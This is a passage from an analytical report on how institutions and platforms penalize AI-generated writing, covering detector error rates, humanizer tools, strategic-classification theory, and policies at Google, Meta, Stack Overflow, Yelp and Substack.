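| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | +24% | +46% |

In bioRxiv, the biology archive, the first group gained 89% and adopters as a whole 53%. The gap is large enough to change who publishes. If two researchers, one from each group, each posted ten papers to SSRN over some period, these estimates imply that they would post about 19 and 15 after adoption. An origin-based rule that penalized all AI-assisted papers would therefore most harm researchers working in a second language, who seem to gain the most from assistance.

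Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole increase. People who use it may differ from those who don't, and researchers who write more abstracts in a productive year have more chances to be marked as adopters. They also inferred native language from names and institutions, which is crude. But a bias could explain the whole gap between these groups only if it affected them to different degrees.

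Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Fluent, sophisticated writing will therefore increasingly mislead editors who treat it as a sign of careful research. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely on an author's reputation and institution instead, which would hurt many of the researchers whom language help was supposed to bring in.

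The case for letting people with disabilities use these tools depends less on output. Someone who can't type may dictate an essay and have a model remove the false starts and add punctuation. Someone with dyslexia may need spelling corrected in every line, and a person who uses a communication aid may select a few words and let software complete the sentence. Without this help, they often have to write much less or ask another person for help, which a detector wouldn't find. The results for researchers don't show the size of these benefits, since scientists who post preprints can already write long documents. Controlled comparisons of the same people working with and without a tool would measure them properly.

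Readers and viewers benefit too. A deaf viewer may depend on automatic captions, a blind reader on a generated description of a photograph, and a migrant on a machine translation of a public notice. A platform that demoted everything involving a model would make automatically captioned videos harder to find than uncaptioned ones. These people need accuracy, because they usually can't check the original.

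### When help changes the meaning

The case for exempting language help assumes that the model leaves the content alone, which it doesn't always do. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews* used a language model to check whether polished reviews contained points that the human reviewer had not made. Some polishing instructions led to more new content than others, and those instructions also tended to result in more reviews being classified as AI. For the main test, the researchers therefore told the polishing models to preserve the content, withheld the paper under review from them, and discarded any review that had grown by more than a quarter.

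Some models are also much worse than others at preserving meaning. At the 10% setting in the Arabic study, articles from nine of the ten models scored at least 92% similar in meaning to the originals, while Qwen-3's averaged 81%. Even a high score doesn't rule out a serious error, because it compares texts as a whole. Changing a dose from 10 to 100 milligrams would probably hardly affect it.

Machine translation is riskiest when the person using it can't read the result. A researcher who reads English well but writes it slowly can catch a mistranslated term in their own paper. In some small-language editions of Wikipedia, however, outsiders have posted machine-translated articles in languages they don't speak, and few people were available to correct them. These pages can mislead readers even when the source article is accurate, and a rule that automatically exempted translation would allow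 them. Requiring a competent speaker to check the text would exclude them and still allow the researcher's paper.

### Exemptions and how to prove them

Many publishers already let authors use AI to improve their language, and Meta's new labelling rule exempts minimal edits. English Wikipedia has long told editors that an unedited machine translation is worse than no article. The Decoder reports that the AI detector Pangram 3.0 introduced separate labels for light and moderate AI assistance. Light assistance covers spelling, grammar and translation, while moderate assistance means the model probably rewrote larger sections or added material.

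Pangram's labels for AI assistance can confuse people who want to check their own work. When Pangram introduced them, it showed free users lightly assisted text as human. A student with a free account could therefore see "human" while a university with a paid account saw "lightly AI-assisted" for the same essay. When it released version 3.3, Pangram also reported a slight rise in false positives on human text that had been run through Google Translate.

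Suppose 5,000 peer reviewers follow a polish-only rule and use a model only to improve their wording. If a detector labels 3% of their reviews fully AI, 150 honest reviewers face an accusation. At the 0.01% rate that Pangram reports for version 4 on student writing, the expected number is less than one. The paper's conclusion that polish-only rules can't be enforced was reasonable for the detectors it tested in March 2026. Someone now needs to repeat the test on the newer version, with reviews written under ordinary conditions.

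Writers can also protect themselves by keeping the original. EditLens estimates how much a model changed from the final text alone, but a teacher who has the student's draft can compare the two. For a translation, the original is the text in the first language, and for dictation it is the recording. A single file is weak evidence, because a model can produce a convincing rough draft on request. A version history that shows the text growing over several days is harder to fake, and a conversation about the work is harder still.

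This puts the burden of proof on the people who are entitled to help, and some of them would have to reveal a disability to a teacher or moderator to meet it. Universities usually avoid this disclosure by having a specialist office approve a tool for a named student in advance, so the teacher learns only that the student may use it. Platforms have no such office for millions of anonymous users. Approval also determines only which tool a student may use. A student allowed to dictate through a chatbot could still ask it to write the whole essay, so the examiner may still need evidence that the ideas are the student's own.

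## How do people respond when machine involvement is penalized?

When people face a penalty for using AI, some stop using it, others disguise it, and some who never used it change how they write. Most tests of AI detectors use texts whose writers had no reason to hide anything, but outside a test, people can lose a grade or a career over a flag. In March 2026 a major publisher pulled a horror novel days before its US release, partly because Pangram had identified the text as AI-generated, according to The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*. The news site Indicator notes that the more a flag would hurt people's reputations, the more reason they have to find a way around detectors.

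### Why people change what a rule measures

People can respond to a penalty for machine involvement by making a false article look human-written without making it any truer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, describes four ways this can happen, and two of them apply to AI penalties. In adversarial Goodhart, people game the measure on purpose. In causal Goodhart, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the measure may not change the goal.

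Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned the idea into a game with two players. The Jury publishes a rule f that gives each input +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). The Contestant sees the rule and may change an input x into y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the y that maximizes:

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected Contestant makes a change only if some acceptable version costs less than 2 to reach. In other words, people alter the feature a rule measures when passing is worth more to them than the change costs.

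Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits pupils from homes with many books because such pupils do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books. Suppose the school wants families with at least 50 books, a book costs $10, and a place is worth $505 to any family. If the school sets the bar at 50 books, even a family with none will spend $500 to get in. If it raises the bar to 100, a family with 50 books will pay $500 to reach it, but a family with 49 won't pay $510. The school then admits exactly the families it wanted. Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of costs like these, a decision-maker who anticipates gaming can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible.

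But every family with 50 to 99 books now has to buy books it doesn't want. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this the social burden, the average minimum cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. They prove, for a similar class of costs, that any rule more accurate than the naive one also imposes a higher social burden.

The burden can also be unequal. Suppose books cost some families $20 each, and they can afford only 25 more. A bar of 100 then shuts out the families in this group who own 50 to 74 books, even though they are qualified. A bar of 75 would let them in, but it would also admit families who pay $10 a book and own as few as 25. Any bar between 75 and 100 makes both errors. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves more generally that whenever one group finds it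 harder to alter its features, the best available rule wrongly admits some of the advantaged group and wrongly excludes some of the disadvantaged one.

Raising the bar works for the school because faking costs more the further a family is from it. With AI text, people can buy a humanizer, a tool that rewrites the text so that detectors classify it as human writing, and it costs about the same whether a model wrote one paragraph or the whole essay. A stricter detector setting would catch some of the disguised text, but it would also flag more honest writers.

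Disguising machine involvement is also pure gaming in the sense of *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), which separates changes that improve the quality a rule is meant to judge from changes that affect only the score. Disguising an essay leaves its argument and mistakes unchanged, and the student still didn't write it.

### What disguise does to a detector

Suppose people submit 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are AI-written, to a detector with 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%. If 80% of the AI users then disguise their texts, and recall on those texts falls to 20%, the detector catches 160 of the 800 disguised texts and 190 of the other 200.

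| | Nobody disguises | 80% of AI users disguise |
|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 950 | 350 |
| Human texts flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Recall | 95% | 35% |
| Positive predictive value | 95% | 89% |
| AI texts among those not flagged | 50 of 9,005 (0.6%) | 650 of 9,605 (6.8%) |

The positive predictive value barely drops, so a university that checked only whether its flags were correct might not notice that it now misses two-thirds of the AI text. It also now catches a different mix of people, since those who didn't disguise their text are 20% of the AI users but 54% of the correct flags. Some are careless, and others may have used a model to tidy up their own draft and seen nothing to hide.

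A verdict of "human" also becomes less reliable when people disguise AI-written text. Without disguise, about 1 in 180 of the texts rated human is AI-written, compared with 1 in 15 with disguise. A high school teacher in New York told The Atlantic that Pangram had rated papers 100% human when the teacher did not believe they were human-written.

Disguise is tempting because, on the same numbers, it cuts an AI user's chance of being flagged by 75 percentage points, from 95% to 20%. If the tool costs $20, it is worth buying whenever a flag would cost the user more than about $27, as nearly any failed assignment would.

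### Humanizers

Demand for humanizers is large. NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* (2026) reports that the founder of an academic integrity company tracked 43 of them, which had 33.9 million website visits in October 2025. Turnitin keeps a list of 150 such tools, with subscriptions of up to $50. Both companies sell ways to combat cheating, and the visit count doesn't show how many people used the tools. NBC News also found that some buyers don't use AI for their work at all and only want to avoid a false accusation.

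Some humanizers are very effective. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested one commercial humanizer on machine rewrites of academic abstracts. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it raised the share that Pangram missed from 13.5% to 96.6%, and the share that GPTZero missed from 38.4% to 96.1%. With a humanizer that effective, recall in the example above would be about 22% instead of 35%. An author who had a model lightly edit an abstract was more than ten times as likely to be flagged as one who put a machine rewrite through the humanizer.

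Those results cover one humanizer and a version of Pangram that the company has since replaced. Other humanizers do much worse. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) uses a public leaderboard that runs 11 commercial tools on the same AI-written texts and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average probability of human authorship ranged from 13% for the weakest tool to 96% for the strongest. Buyers can't easily tell the weak tools from the strong ones. Asking a model to imitate a particular author also got 10% to 18% of Epoch AI's passages past three leading detectors.

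Detector companies adapt to humanizers. In August 2025, for example, Turnitin released an update to recognise text that humanizers had modified. Wang and colleagues instead asked a general-purpose model called Jev who had written each passage. They compared US government texts with versions that an AI and then a humanizer had rewritten. With each detector set to flag 5% of the human originals, Jev caught 57% of the humanized versions, while four free detectors caught between 5% and 20%. But at its ordinary cut-off of 0.5, Jev also called 24% of the human originals AI, a false positive rate too high for any university to use.

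Disguising machine involvement also does some damage to the text, which matters if the penalty was meant to reduce misinformation. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases survived. Each of the 11 commercial tools changed or dropped at least one of them in 35% to 65% of the texts that contained any. Most of the changes were to phrases in quotation marks, and many of these were sample wording, not somebody's actual words. For numbers and names alone, the range was 11% to 58%. The two worst tools altered 13 of the 56 numbers.

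The sample was small, with only 20 suitable texts per tool, and the count includes harmless changes such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years". An open model did better on government text, keeping at least 97% of the numbers. So disguising AI text doesn't have to introduce errors, but commercial tools often do, and an article that was accurate before may no longer be.

Readers also get worse prose. In the study of abstracts, the humanizer lengthened the average text from 180 to 229 words and reduced the variety of its vocabulary, without adding any new research.

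### Words that writers dropped

In March and April 2024, researchers published lists of words that had become suspiciously common in academic writing since ChatGPT's release, such as "delve", "intricate" and "pivotal". Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked such words in about 1.3 million abstracts on the preprint archive arXiv. Use of the words on the best-known lists began to decline in April 2024. Use of "significant" and "additionally", which Geng and Trotta had themselves linked to ChatGPT, kept rising.

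Another research group suggested that the decline came from a new model, GPT-4o, with a different vocabulary. Geng and Trotta reply that GPT-4o came out in May, after the drop had begun, and that authors were probably avoiding words with a bad reputation. The contrast with "significant" fits their explanation, because the word is too ordinary to look suspicious and fewer people had read the paper that named it. That paper had 11 citations by early 2025, compared with 58 and 87 for the papers behind the famous lists. The timing argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since it depends on a difference of about a month.

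The same thing happened in full papers. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction, published between 1982 and 2026. Words typical of AI spiked around 2024 and then faded. Researchers in this field are unlikely to have given up AI over the same two years, so a count of these words would now understate its use. Kosch and colleagues conclude that a list of marker words quickly becomes outdated. They also cite evidence that the words spread into academics' speech on podcasts, so some people may be avoiding words in writing that had become part of their own vocabulary.

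Many readers regard the em-dash as a sign of chatbot prose, yet its use rose in medical preprints, according to *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), and in the press releases of US members of Congress between 2021 and 2025, according to *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026). Individual writers may have given up the dash while the total rose, but a sign doesn't disappear just because people know about it. Some writers who use the dash may not care whether readers suspect a machine.

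### Honest writers who change their prose

Some people who write without AI also change their writing to try to avoid being flagged. Aldan Creo, a graduate student at the University of California San Diego who studies AI detection, told NBC News that a teaching assistant had wrongly accused him of using AI for a report. The university corrected his grade, but Creo now sometimes leaves words misspelled or uses Spanish sentence structures, and he runs all his work through a detector first. Brittany Carr, a student at Liberty University, got failing grades on three flagged assignments, including one she had first written by hand. After that, she changed every passage that Grammarly's detector highlighted until it rated the whole text human. "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors," she said.

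NBC News spoke to only ten students and teachers, so these accounts don't show how common the habit is, and it isn't clear whether the changes work. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) points out that people who don't know exactly how a rule works may spend effort on the wrong feature. There is reason to expect this here, because in the comparison of manuscripts before and after human editing, the same edits raised the flag rate of some detectors and lowered that of others. An honest student who uses a humanizer does break a rule against machine involvement, because the humanizer is itself an AI that rewrites the text.

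This is a social burden in the sense that Milli and colleagues defined. In the example with 10,000 texts, suppose each of the 9,000 honest writers spends half an hour checking and roughening a text. Even if that prevented all 45 wrong flags, it would take 100 hours of work to prevent each one. A student with a 0.5% risk of being wrongly flagged might still find the half hour worthwhile if a flag would be worse than losing 100 hours, and Carr was afraid of losing her financial aid. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the same effort would prevent about one flag, but students often don't know which detector their teacher uses.

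Others collect proof that they did their own writing. Grammarly's Authorship tool records a student's work on a document and shows which passages the student typed, pasted or generated, how long the student spent, and when they visited other sites. Students created as many as 5 million Authorship reports in a year, the company told NBC News, but didn't submit most of them. They apparently kept the rest in case of an accusation.

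Version histories become weaker proof of human writing as people learn to fake them. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes "autotypers", which enter AI text into a document at human speed and add invented typos and revisions. These tools appeared because teachers had started checking version histories. Honest students have to let software watch them work, even though cheats can buy a tool to fool it. The report adds that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for premium writing tools, and that some companies sell detectors to schools while selling students tools to beat them.

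### Hidden use

Penalties also discourage people from disclosing AI use. Students told Fortune (2025) that they often avoid asking teachers what the rules allow, because admitting to any use could mark them as cheaters. Studies cited by Kosch and colleagues estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024, while explicit acknowledgment remained rare.

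Readers mark down work labelled as AI-made, which gives authors a reason to hide their AI use. Suppose an author loses 1 unit of reputation by disclosing AI use and 10 by being caught hiding it. If a detector catches 95% of hidden use, the expected loss from hiding is 9.5 units, and the author does better to disclose. If a humanizer cuts the chance of detection to 4%, the expected loss falls to 0.4 units, and a self-interested author will keep quiet. The penalty for disclosure then falls mostly on conscientious authors, who still disclose. An institution can change this by reducing the penalty, for example by accepting declared language help without deducting marks.

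### Do penalties deter anyone?

Some people respond to a penalty by doing the work themselves. The clearest data come from *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, for which Reagle (2026) ran Pangram on a sample of students' short reading responses from one digital communication course, going back to 2019.

| Term | Responses sampled | Flagged as AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to spring 2022 | 228 | 0% |
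| Autumn 2022 | 50 | 0% |
| Spring 2023 | 50 | 6% |
| Autumn 2023 | 50 | 6% |
| Spring 2024 | 50 | 26% |
| Spring 2025 | 50 | 18% |
| Autumn 2025 | 50 | 42% |
| Spring 2026 | 50 | 6% |

Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses that Reagle dates to before ChatGPT's release, so false positives probably explain very little of the later rise. The fall from 42% to 6% coincided with much stricter enforcement in spring 2026, when Reagle scanned every response and told students so. He gave zeros for AI-written responses and referred students who lied about using AI to the university's conduct office. Students also had to link to the version history of their writing, and he reviewed how their drafts had developed.

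Reagle says he doesn't know whether students stopped using AI or got better at hiding it. Suppose 42% of responses were still AI-written in spring 2026, and Pangram catches 95% of undisguised AI text but only 4% of text run through a humanizer. For the flagged share to fall to 6%, students would have had to disguise nearly nine in ten of the AI responses and produce a convincing version history for each. That seems unlikely within one term, so some of the drop in flagged responses was probably a real decline in AI use.

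But some of those students may have left. An unprecedented number dropped Reagle's courses in the first week that year, after he explained the policy. The figures also come from only 50 responses a term, some presumably by the same students. Reagle could sample only what was still on the students' wiki pages, so anyone who deleted or rewrote a response after getting a zero would have lowered the figure.

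The theory of strategic classification offers an explanation for why this regime worked better than a rule on paper. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits to the theory's model. A person compares the cost of honest improvement with the cost of faking plus the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. In the paper's example, an applicant can earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6 units or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses 2 units if an audit detects the fake. When the chance of detection is 5%, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. When it is 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0 and the applicant earns the credential.

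Most AI rules resemble the first case because faking takes little effort and few people check. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied relied on a signed promise and ran no detector, and many of the essays were still AI-written. In November 2026, England's Office for Students and the charity Advance HE published research drawing on 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, it found that a significant proportion of assessments are unsupervised and that students can complete many of them to a high standard with AI and little effort.

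Audits also accuse honest people, so more checking isn't always better. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, overall welfare is highest when there is just enough auditing to deter gaming, and falls beyond that point. The decision to cheat depends only on the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations therefore prefers few checks and severe penalties, even though frequent checks and mild penalties are better for society. Reagle's policy was close to frequent checks with mild penalties. He checked everything, and the usual penalty was a zero on one short response, so a wrongly flagged student would have lost far less than one facing suspension.

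Even so, Reagle considers the policy's side effects unsustainable. In the spring term he received his lowest teaching evaluations since 2019, which he attributes partly to resentment of the enforcement. He plans to stop requiring well-written responses, ask for a brief question or insight instead, and rely more on quizzes in class. The penalty may have reduced AI use in the writing assignment, but its unpopularity is also helping to end the assignment. Constantin (2026), in *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*, argues that schools' real problem is what they chose to measure. Reagle seems to have reached a similar conclusion, which he regrets.

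### Gaming a rule about accuracy

People game accuracy-based rules as well. The comparison that matters is what each kind of rule gets them to change.

| Response | Penalty for machine involvement | Penalty for false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | Writes without AI; the claims may be as false as before | Corrects or drops the false claim |
| Gaming | Disguises the AI text; the claims stay the same or pick up errors | Makes the claim vague or technically true |
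| Precaution by an honest writer | Roughens the prose, records drafts | Adds a source, or leaves out a true claim that is hard to prove |

Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer can get a message past a filter by removing its malware link, but the message then loses its purpose. Something similar happens with false claims. Someone selling a tea with the claim that it cures diabetes can instead say that many people feel better after drinking it. The new wording may pass a fact-check, but it is a weaker advertisement and less likely to persuade a reader to stop taking insulin. Evading an accuracy rule therefore makes a falsehood less persuasive, whereas evading an origin-based rule only requires paying for a tool that disguises machine-written text.

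In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people improve when improving is easy and manipulate when it is hard. A blogger who got a date wrong will probably correct it, since the correction takes a minute and doesn't hurt the article. Someone whose whole argument depends on a false claim has much more to lose by correcting it, and will look for wording that gets the claim past the filter.

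Technically true but misleading claims are the most worrying result. A post could correctly state that 40 people died within a month of a vaccination but omit that about 40 people in a group of that size and age die in any month. That may mislead readers as much as a lie, and it is harder for a fact-checker to refute. Vague claims also pass checks like the one Dolezal and colleagues ran on web pages, so a platform that ranked pages by a similar score would reward writers for avoiding checkable claims.

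These are serious weaknesses, but origin-based rules share them. Anyone can write a misleading half-truth by hand, and most misleading videos on X are real footage in a false context, which passes an origin-based rule without any disguise. For misinformation, gaming an accuracy rule will usually leave readers better off than gaming an origin-based one, because it weakens the falsehood instead of leaving it intact. An experiment could measure the difference by showing separate groups a false claim, its vague version or its technically true version, and comparing what they believe afterwards.

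To avoid being penalized, honest writers may add a source to satisfy a fact-checker, which helps readers, or a misspelling to satisfy a detector, which doesn't. Accuracy rules can still silence people who are right but can't yet prove it, such as a nurse who notices a drug's side effect before any study has confirmed it.

Coursework is different because a student who responds to an AI penalty by writing the essay has done what the teacher wanted. But writing an essay takes hours, and a student can disguise AI text in minutes.

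## How do platforms and search engines treat AI content, and what do labels do to belief?

Platforms disagree about what to penalize. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Thirteen had no rule that specifically governed AI content. Twenty-five of the other 27 applied their ordinary rules to it, so an AI-made scam broke the same rule as any other scam. Eighteen asked users to label AI content or labelled it themselves. Five restricted AI content that broke no other rule, though two of those, the image library Pixabay and the music site SoundCloud, only required uploaders to hold the necessary rights.

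Only nine platforms defined AI content, and their definitions conflict. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning has "generated or modified". Pixiv, a site for illustrators, counts only work made entirely or mostly by AI. If an illustrator draws a picture by hand and uses an AI tool to fill in part of the sky, the picture counts as AI content on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

| Rule | What it targets | What happens |
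|---|---|---|
| Google on scaled content (since March 2024) | Quality and scale: many low-value pages made to manipulate rankings | The site ranks lower or disappears from results |
| Meta's "High Risk" labels (in use in 2025) | Deception: altered media likely to mislead the public on an important matter | A label, and a pop-up for users who reshare |
| Stack Overflow's ban (since 2022) | Origin: any AI-generated answer | Removal |
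| Yelp's ban (as of 2025) | Origin: any review written or revised with AI | Removal, and account closure for repeated violations |
| Medium's policy (as of 2025) | Origin: fully AI-generated stories | No promotion by the recommendation system |
| Substack's scans (since July 2026) | Origin: how much AI text a post contains | A score, shown to the reader who asks |

### Rules about quality and scale

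Google's spam policy still forbids mass-producing low-value content to manipulate search rankings, "no matter how it's created". Its examples include using generative AI to produce pages that add no value, copying other sites' content and running it through a translator, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The rule therefore covers an agency that pays people to write the same empty article about plumbers for 10,000 towns, but not a transport company that uses software to publish 10,000 accurate bus timetables.

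Google gives similar instructions to its quality raters, the people who score sample results to help it evaluate its systems. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* reports that raters should give the lowest rating to mass-produced pages with no original content or added value, even if they are unsure how the pages were made. Raters can follow this instruction without using an AI detector or wrongly accusing anyone of using AI. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that on May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also apply to the AI-written answers in its search results.

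To apply the policy, Google has to infer a publisher's purpose, which is harder to observe than writing style, and judge whether content has "little value." The policy also doesn't assess accuracy. A single carefully written article full of false medical claims isn't content produced at scale, so catching it depends on Google's other ranking systems.

### Rules about deception

After the case of the looped Biden clip, the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* advised social media companies to aim their policies at the harms they want to prevent, "rather than focusing on the technology used to produce content". Meta now has three labels for manipulated media. Two of them partly follow this advice, and only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply those two.

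- "AI Info" concerns origin. Meta adds it automatically to still images that carry a standard AI marker, and to anything whose uploader discloses AI use.
- "High Risk" concerns deception. It covers media that someone digitally created or altered, with or without AI, and that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter.
- "High Risk AI" has the same test, plus reliable signs that AI was involved.

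The "High Risk" label could therefore cover the looped clip, which Meta's old rule missed. But the label still requires an alteration, so a rule like Meta's wouldn't cover most misleading videos on X, which are real footage with a false caption.

The Oversight Board's 2026 decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* shows how rarely these labels reached the content they were meant for. On June 15, 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI video of ruined buildings, with text presenting it as live footage from Haifa. The poster was in the Philippines, and the page had 161,000 followers. The video got more than 700,000 views. Six users filed nine reports about it, but Meta's automated systems never passed it to a human reviewer. A misinformation classifier sent it to outside fact-checkers, who never reviewed it because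 they had too much else to check.

Meta's automatic labelling worked only on still images. For video, Meta relied on uploaders to disclose AI use, which a page pretending to show live footage of a war would not do. When the Board took up the case, Meta argued that too much time had passed for a label to matter. The Board decided that the video should have had a "High Risk AI" label, and found copies still circulating without labels weeks later. It called Meta's system for labelling video "neither robust nor comprehensive enough".

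The Board did not want the video removed because it found no likely link to imminent violence, and it holds that stopping people from being misled is not on its own a legitimate reason to restrict speech. A label leaves the post up and gives viewers the missing fact. Meta does not automatically demote posts that carry its manipulated media labels, though the pop-up may discourage some people from sharing them. Some Board members thought this too weak in wartime and wanted Meta to also reduce the reach of such posts.

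The page finally came down for reasons unrelated to AI. After the Board asked about the accounts behind it, Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner had another account that Meta had already disabled, and one for using abusive tactics to increase engagement. The Board concluded that enforcing these behaviour rules earlier could have prevented the harm. The page had also been eligible to earn money from its viewers.

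The Board says platforms shouldn't penalize content based on the technology used to make it, yet it now wants Meta to write a separate standard for AI content, with rules on labels, disclosure and records of origin. These positions are in some tension, but the Board explains that the two kinds of rule serve different purposes. Many people who should disclose AI use aren't trying to deceive anyone, and putting disclosure in the misinformation policy confuses them with people who are. This division is sensible as long as viewers understand that an "AI Info" label is not a warning.

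Čejková is more critical of labels in *Meta's Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*. In July 2024, she writes, Meta moved manipulated media from the list of content it removes to the list of content it labels, which leaves each user to work out what to believe. Her example is an AI-made news report on Facebook that used the likeness of a real Czech news anchor. It announced the murder of a prominent cardiologist and had the cardiologist posthumously recommend a miracle cure. A fact-checking group flagged the video and Meta removed it, probably because Meta still removes the most dangerous claims, including promotions of miracle cures. But the user who posted it is back on Facebook and still spreading conspiracy theories.

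In July 2024 the Board ruled on AI-made nude images of two public figures, one Indian and one American. It found that labelling such images isn't enough, because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing them, whether or not anyone thinks they are real. The Board's test is whether the person shown consented, and it treats signs of AI generation as evidence that they did not.

### Rules about origin

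Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers in 2022, soon after the chatbot's release. ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform* reports that the moderators did this because the average rate of correct answers was "quite low". Banning every answer because of the average accuracy makes sense when checking each one takes a lot of work.

Suppose people post 100 generated answers and an expert needs 10 minutes to check each. If 40 are correct, experts spend 25 minutes for every correct answer they find, and writing one may be quicker. If 95 are correct, they spend about 10.5 minutes, nearly all of it confirming correct answers. The argument for the ban therefore depends on how accurate the models are, and the models have improved greatly since 2022.

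Stack Overflow also has a reason for its ban that doesn't depend on accuracy. According to Gao and colleagues, its help page explains that people who want an AI answer can easily get one elsewhere and may already have tried. This argument is at least as strong when models are good, because more people will have asked one before coming to the site. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes an experiment on sister sites that drops the ban but still requires accuracy. Software drafts an answer, which stays hidden until the community has verified and edited it.

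*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared changes in activity between Stack Exchange communities that banned AI content and communities that didn't. After a ban, people asked more questions, but a smaller share of those questions got a satisfactory answer in the expected time. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology.

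After a ban, questions increased on topics where AI is less reliable and people expect social contact, but answering got worse in communities where models can give reliable answers and social contact matters little. So a ban seems to help where AI answers are poor and do some harm where they are good, as one would expect if accuracy were the real concern. Members also wrote more informative and sociable posts, which a comparison of accuracy alone would not show.

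Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, forbids the use of chatbots even "to draft or revise" a review. The ban covers fake reviews by people who never visited a restaurant, but also reviews by real customers who had a model correct their English. Medium, a publishing site, allows AI writing but keeps fully generated stories out of its recommendations. Gao and colleagues think both sites rely more on demoting AI text than on finding and removing all of it because detection is unreliable. Demotion does less harm than removal when a site makes a mistake, but a wrongly demoted writer may never find out.

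Music sites also vary in how they treat AI content. The online music shop Bandcamp announced in January 2026 that it would no longer allow music made wholly or substantially with AI. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'* mentions that Spotify has so much unlabelled AI music that listeners are building their own sites to identify it.

### Substack's scans

Since July 21, 2026, readers of the newsletter platform Substack have been able to run the AI detector Pangram on a post, note or comment and see an estimate of how much of it is AI text. Substack chose this over a ban or a public label. The scan works on texts of more than 100 words published after the launch. Only the person who asks for a scan sees the result, according to The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight 'Claudefishing'*.

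Writers can scan their own drafts before publishing, turn off detection on their posts, and report and remove scans they consider mistaken. They can also add a "How I make this" statement that explains how they work and whether they use AI.

Chris Best, Substack's chief executive, objects to what he calls "Claudefishing", after Anthropic's chatbot Claude, in which readers give their attention to something they think a person wrote when there was no human thought behind it. He says AI itself isn't the problem. According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans* (2026), Substack expects subscribers and sponsors to pay for writing that is verifiably human. The company therefore benefits if readers care about the difference.

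A Substack spokesperson told 404 Media that the tools are not meant to penalize AI-assisted writing and "do not impact discovery on the platform". If so, a high AI score doesn't make a post harder to find, but readers can still penalize the writer by canceling a subscription or posting a screenshot of the score.

Writers objected on several grounds, and some who don't use AI fear being falsely flagged. Alice Lemee, a ghostwriter and writing coach, said that one false accusation could damage a writer's reputation almost irreversibly. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, estimates the false positive rate at about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, scanning a million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 100, a small number for a platform but a serious problem for the writers affected. Straight Arrow News' *Substack's new AI-detection tool has some critics worried about false flags* reports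 that Best accepted the detector "is not perfect" but argued that readers should still have it to help them make their own judgments.

Other writers use AI and don't see why it should count against them. Mack Collier, who wrote for 20 years without it, told readers that it makes his posts better organised and that he would not apologise for using it. McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature*, quotes the writer Monica Herbet, who uses AI but supplies the stories, memories and arguments herself: "The presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human." Human ideas in AI prose are a problem for the tool, which Substack concedes can't tell how much care went into a piece.

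Agents of Influence's *What Can the Pangram AI Detector on Substack Actually Tell You?* raises a third complaint, predicting that the people most likely to scan a post will be those who have already decided that the writer cheated. A score such as "56% AI generated" also looks like harder evidence than the writer's own account, although the writer knows how the post was written and the software can only estimate it. The same newsletter says that disclosure and detection work against each other, because the stigma that scans create gives writers a reason to understate their AI use when they disclose it.

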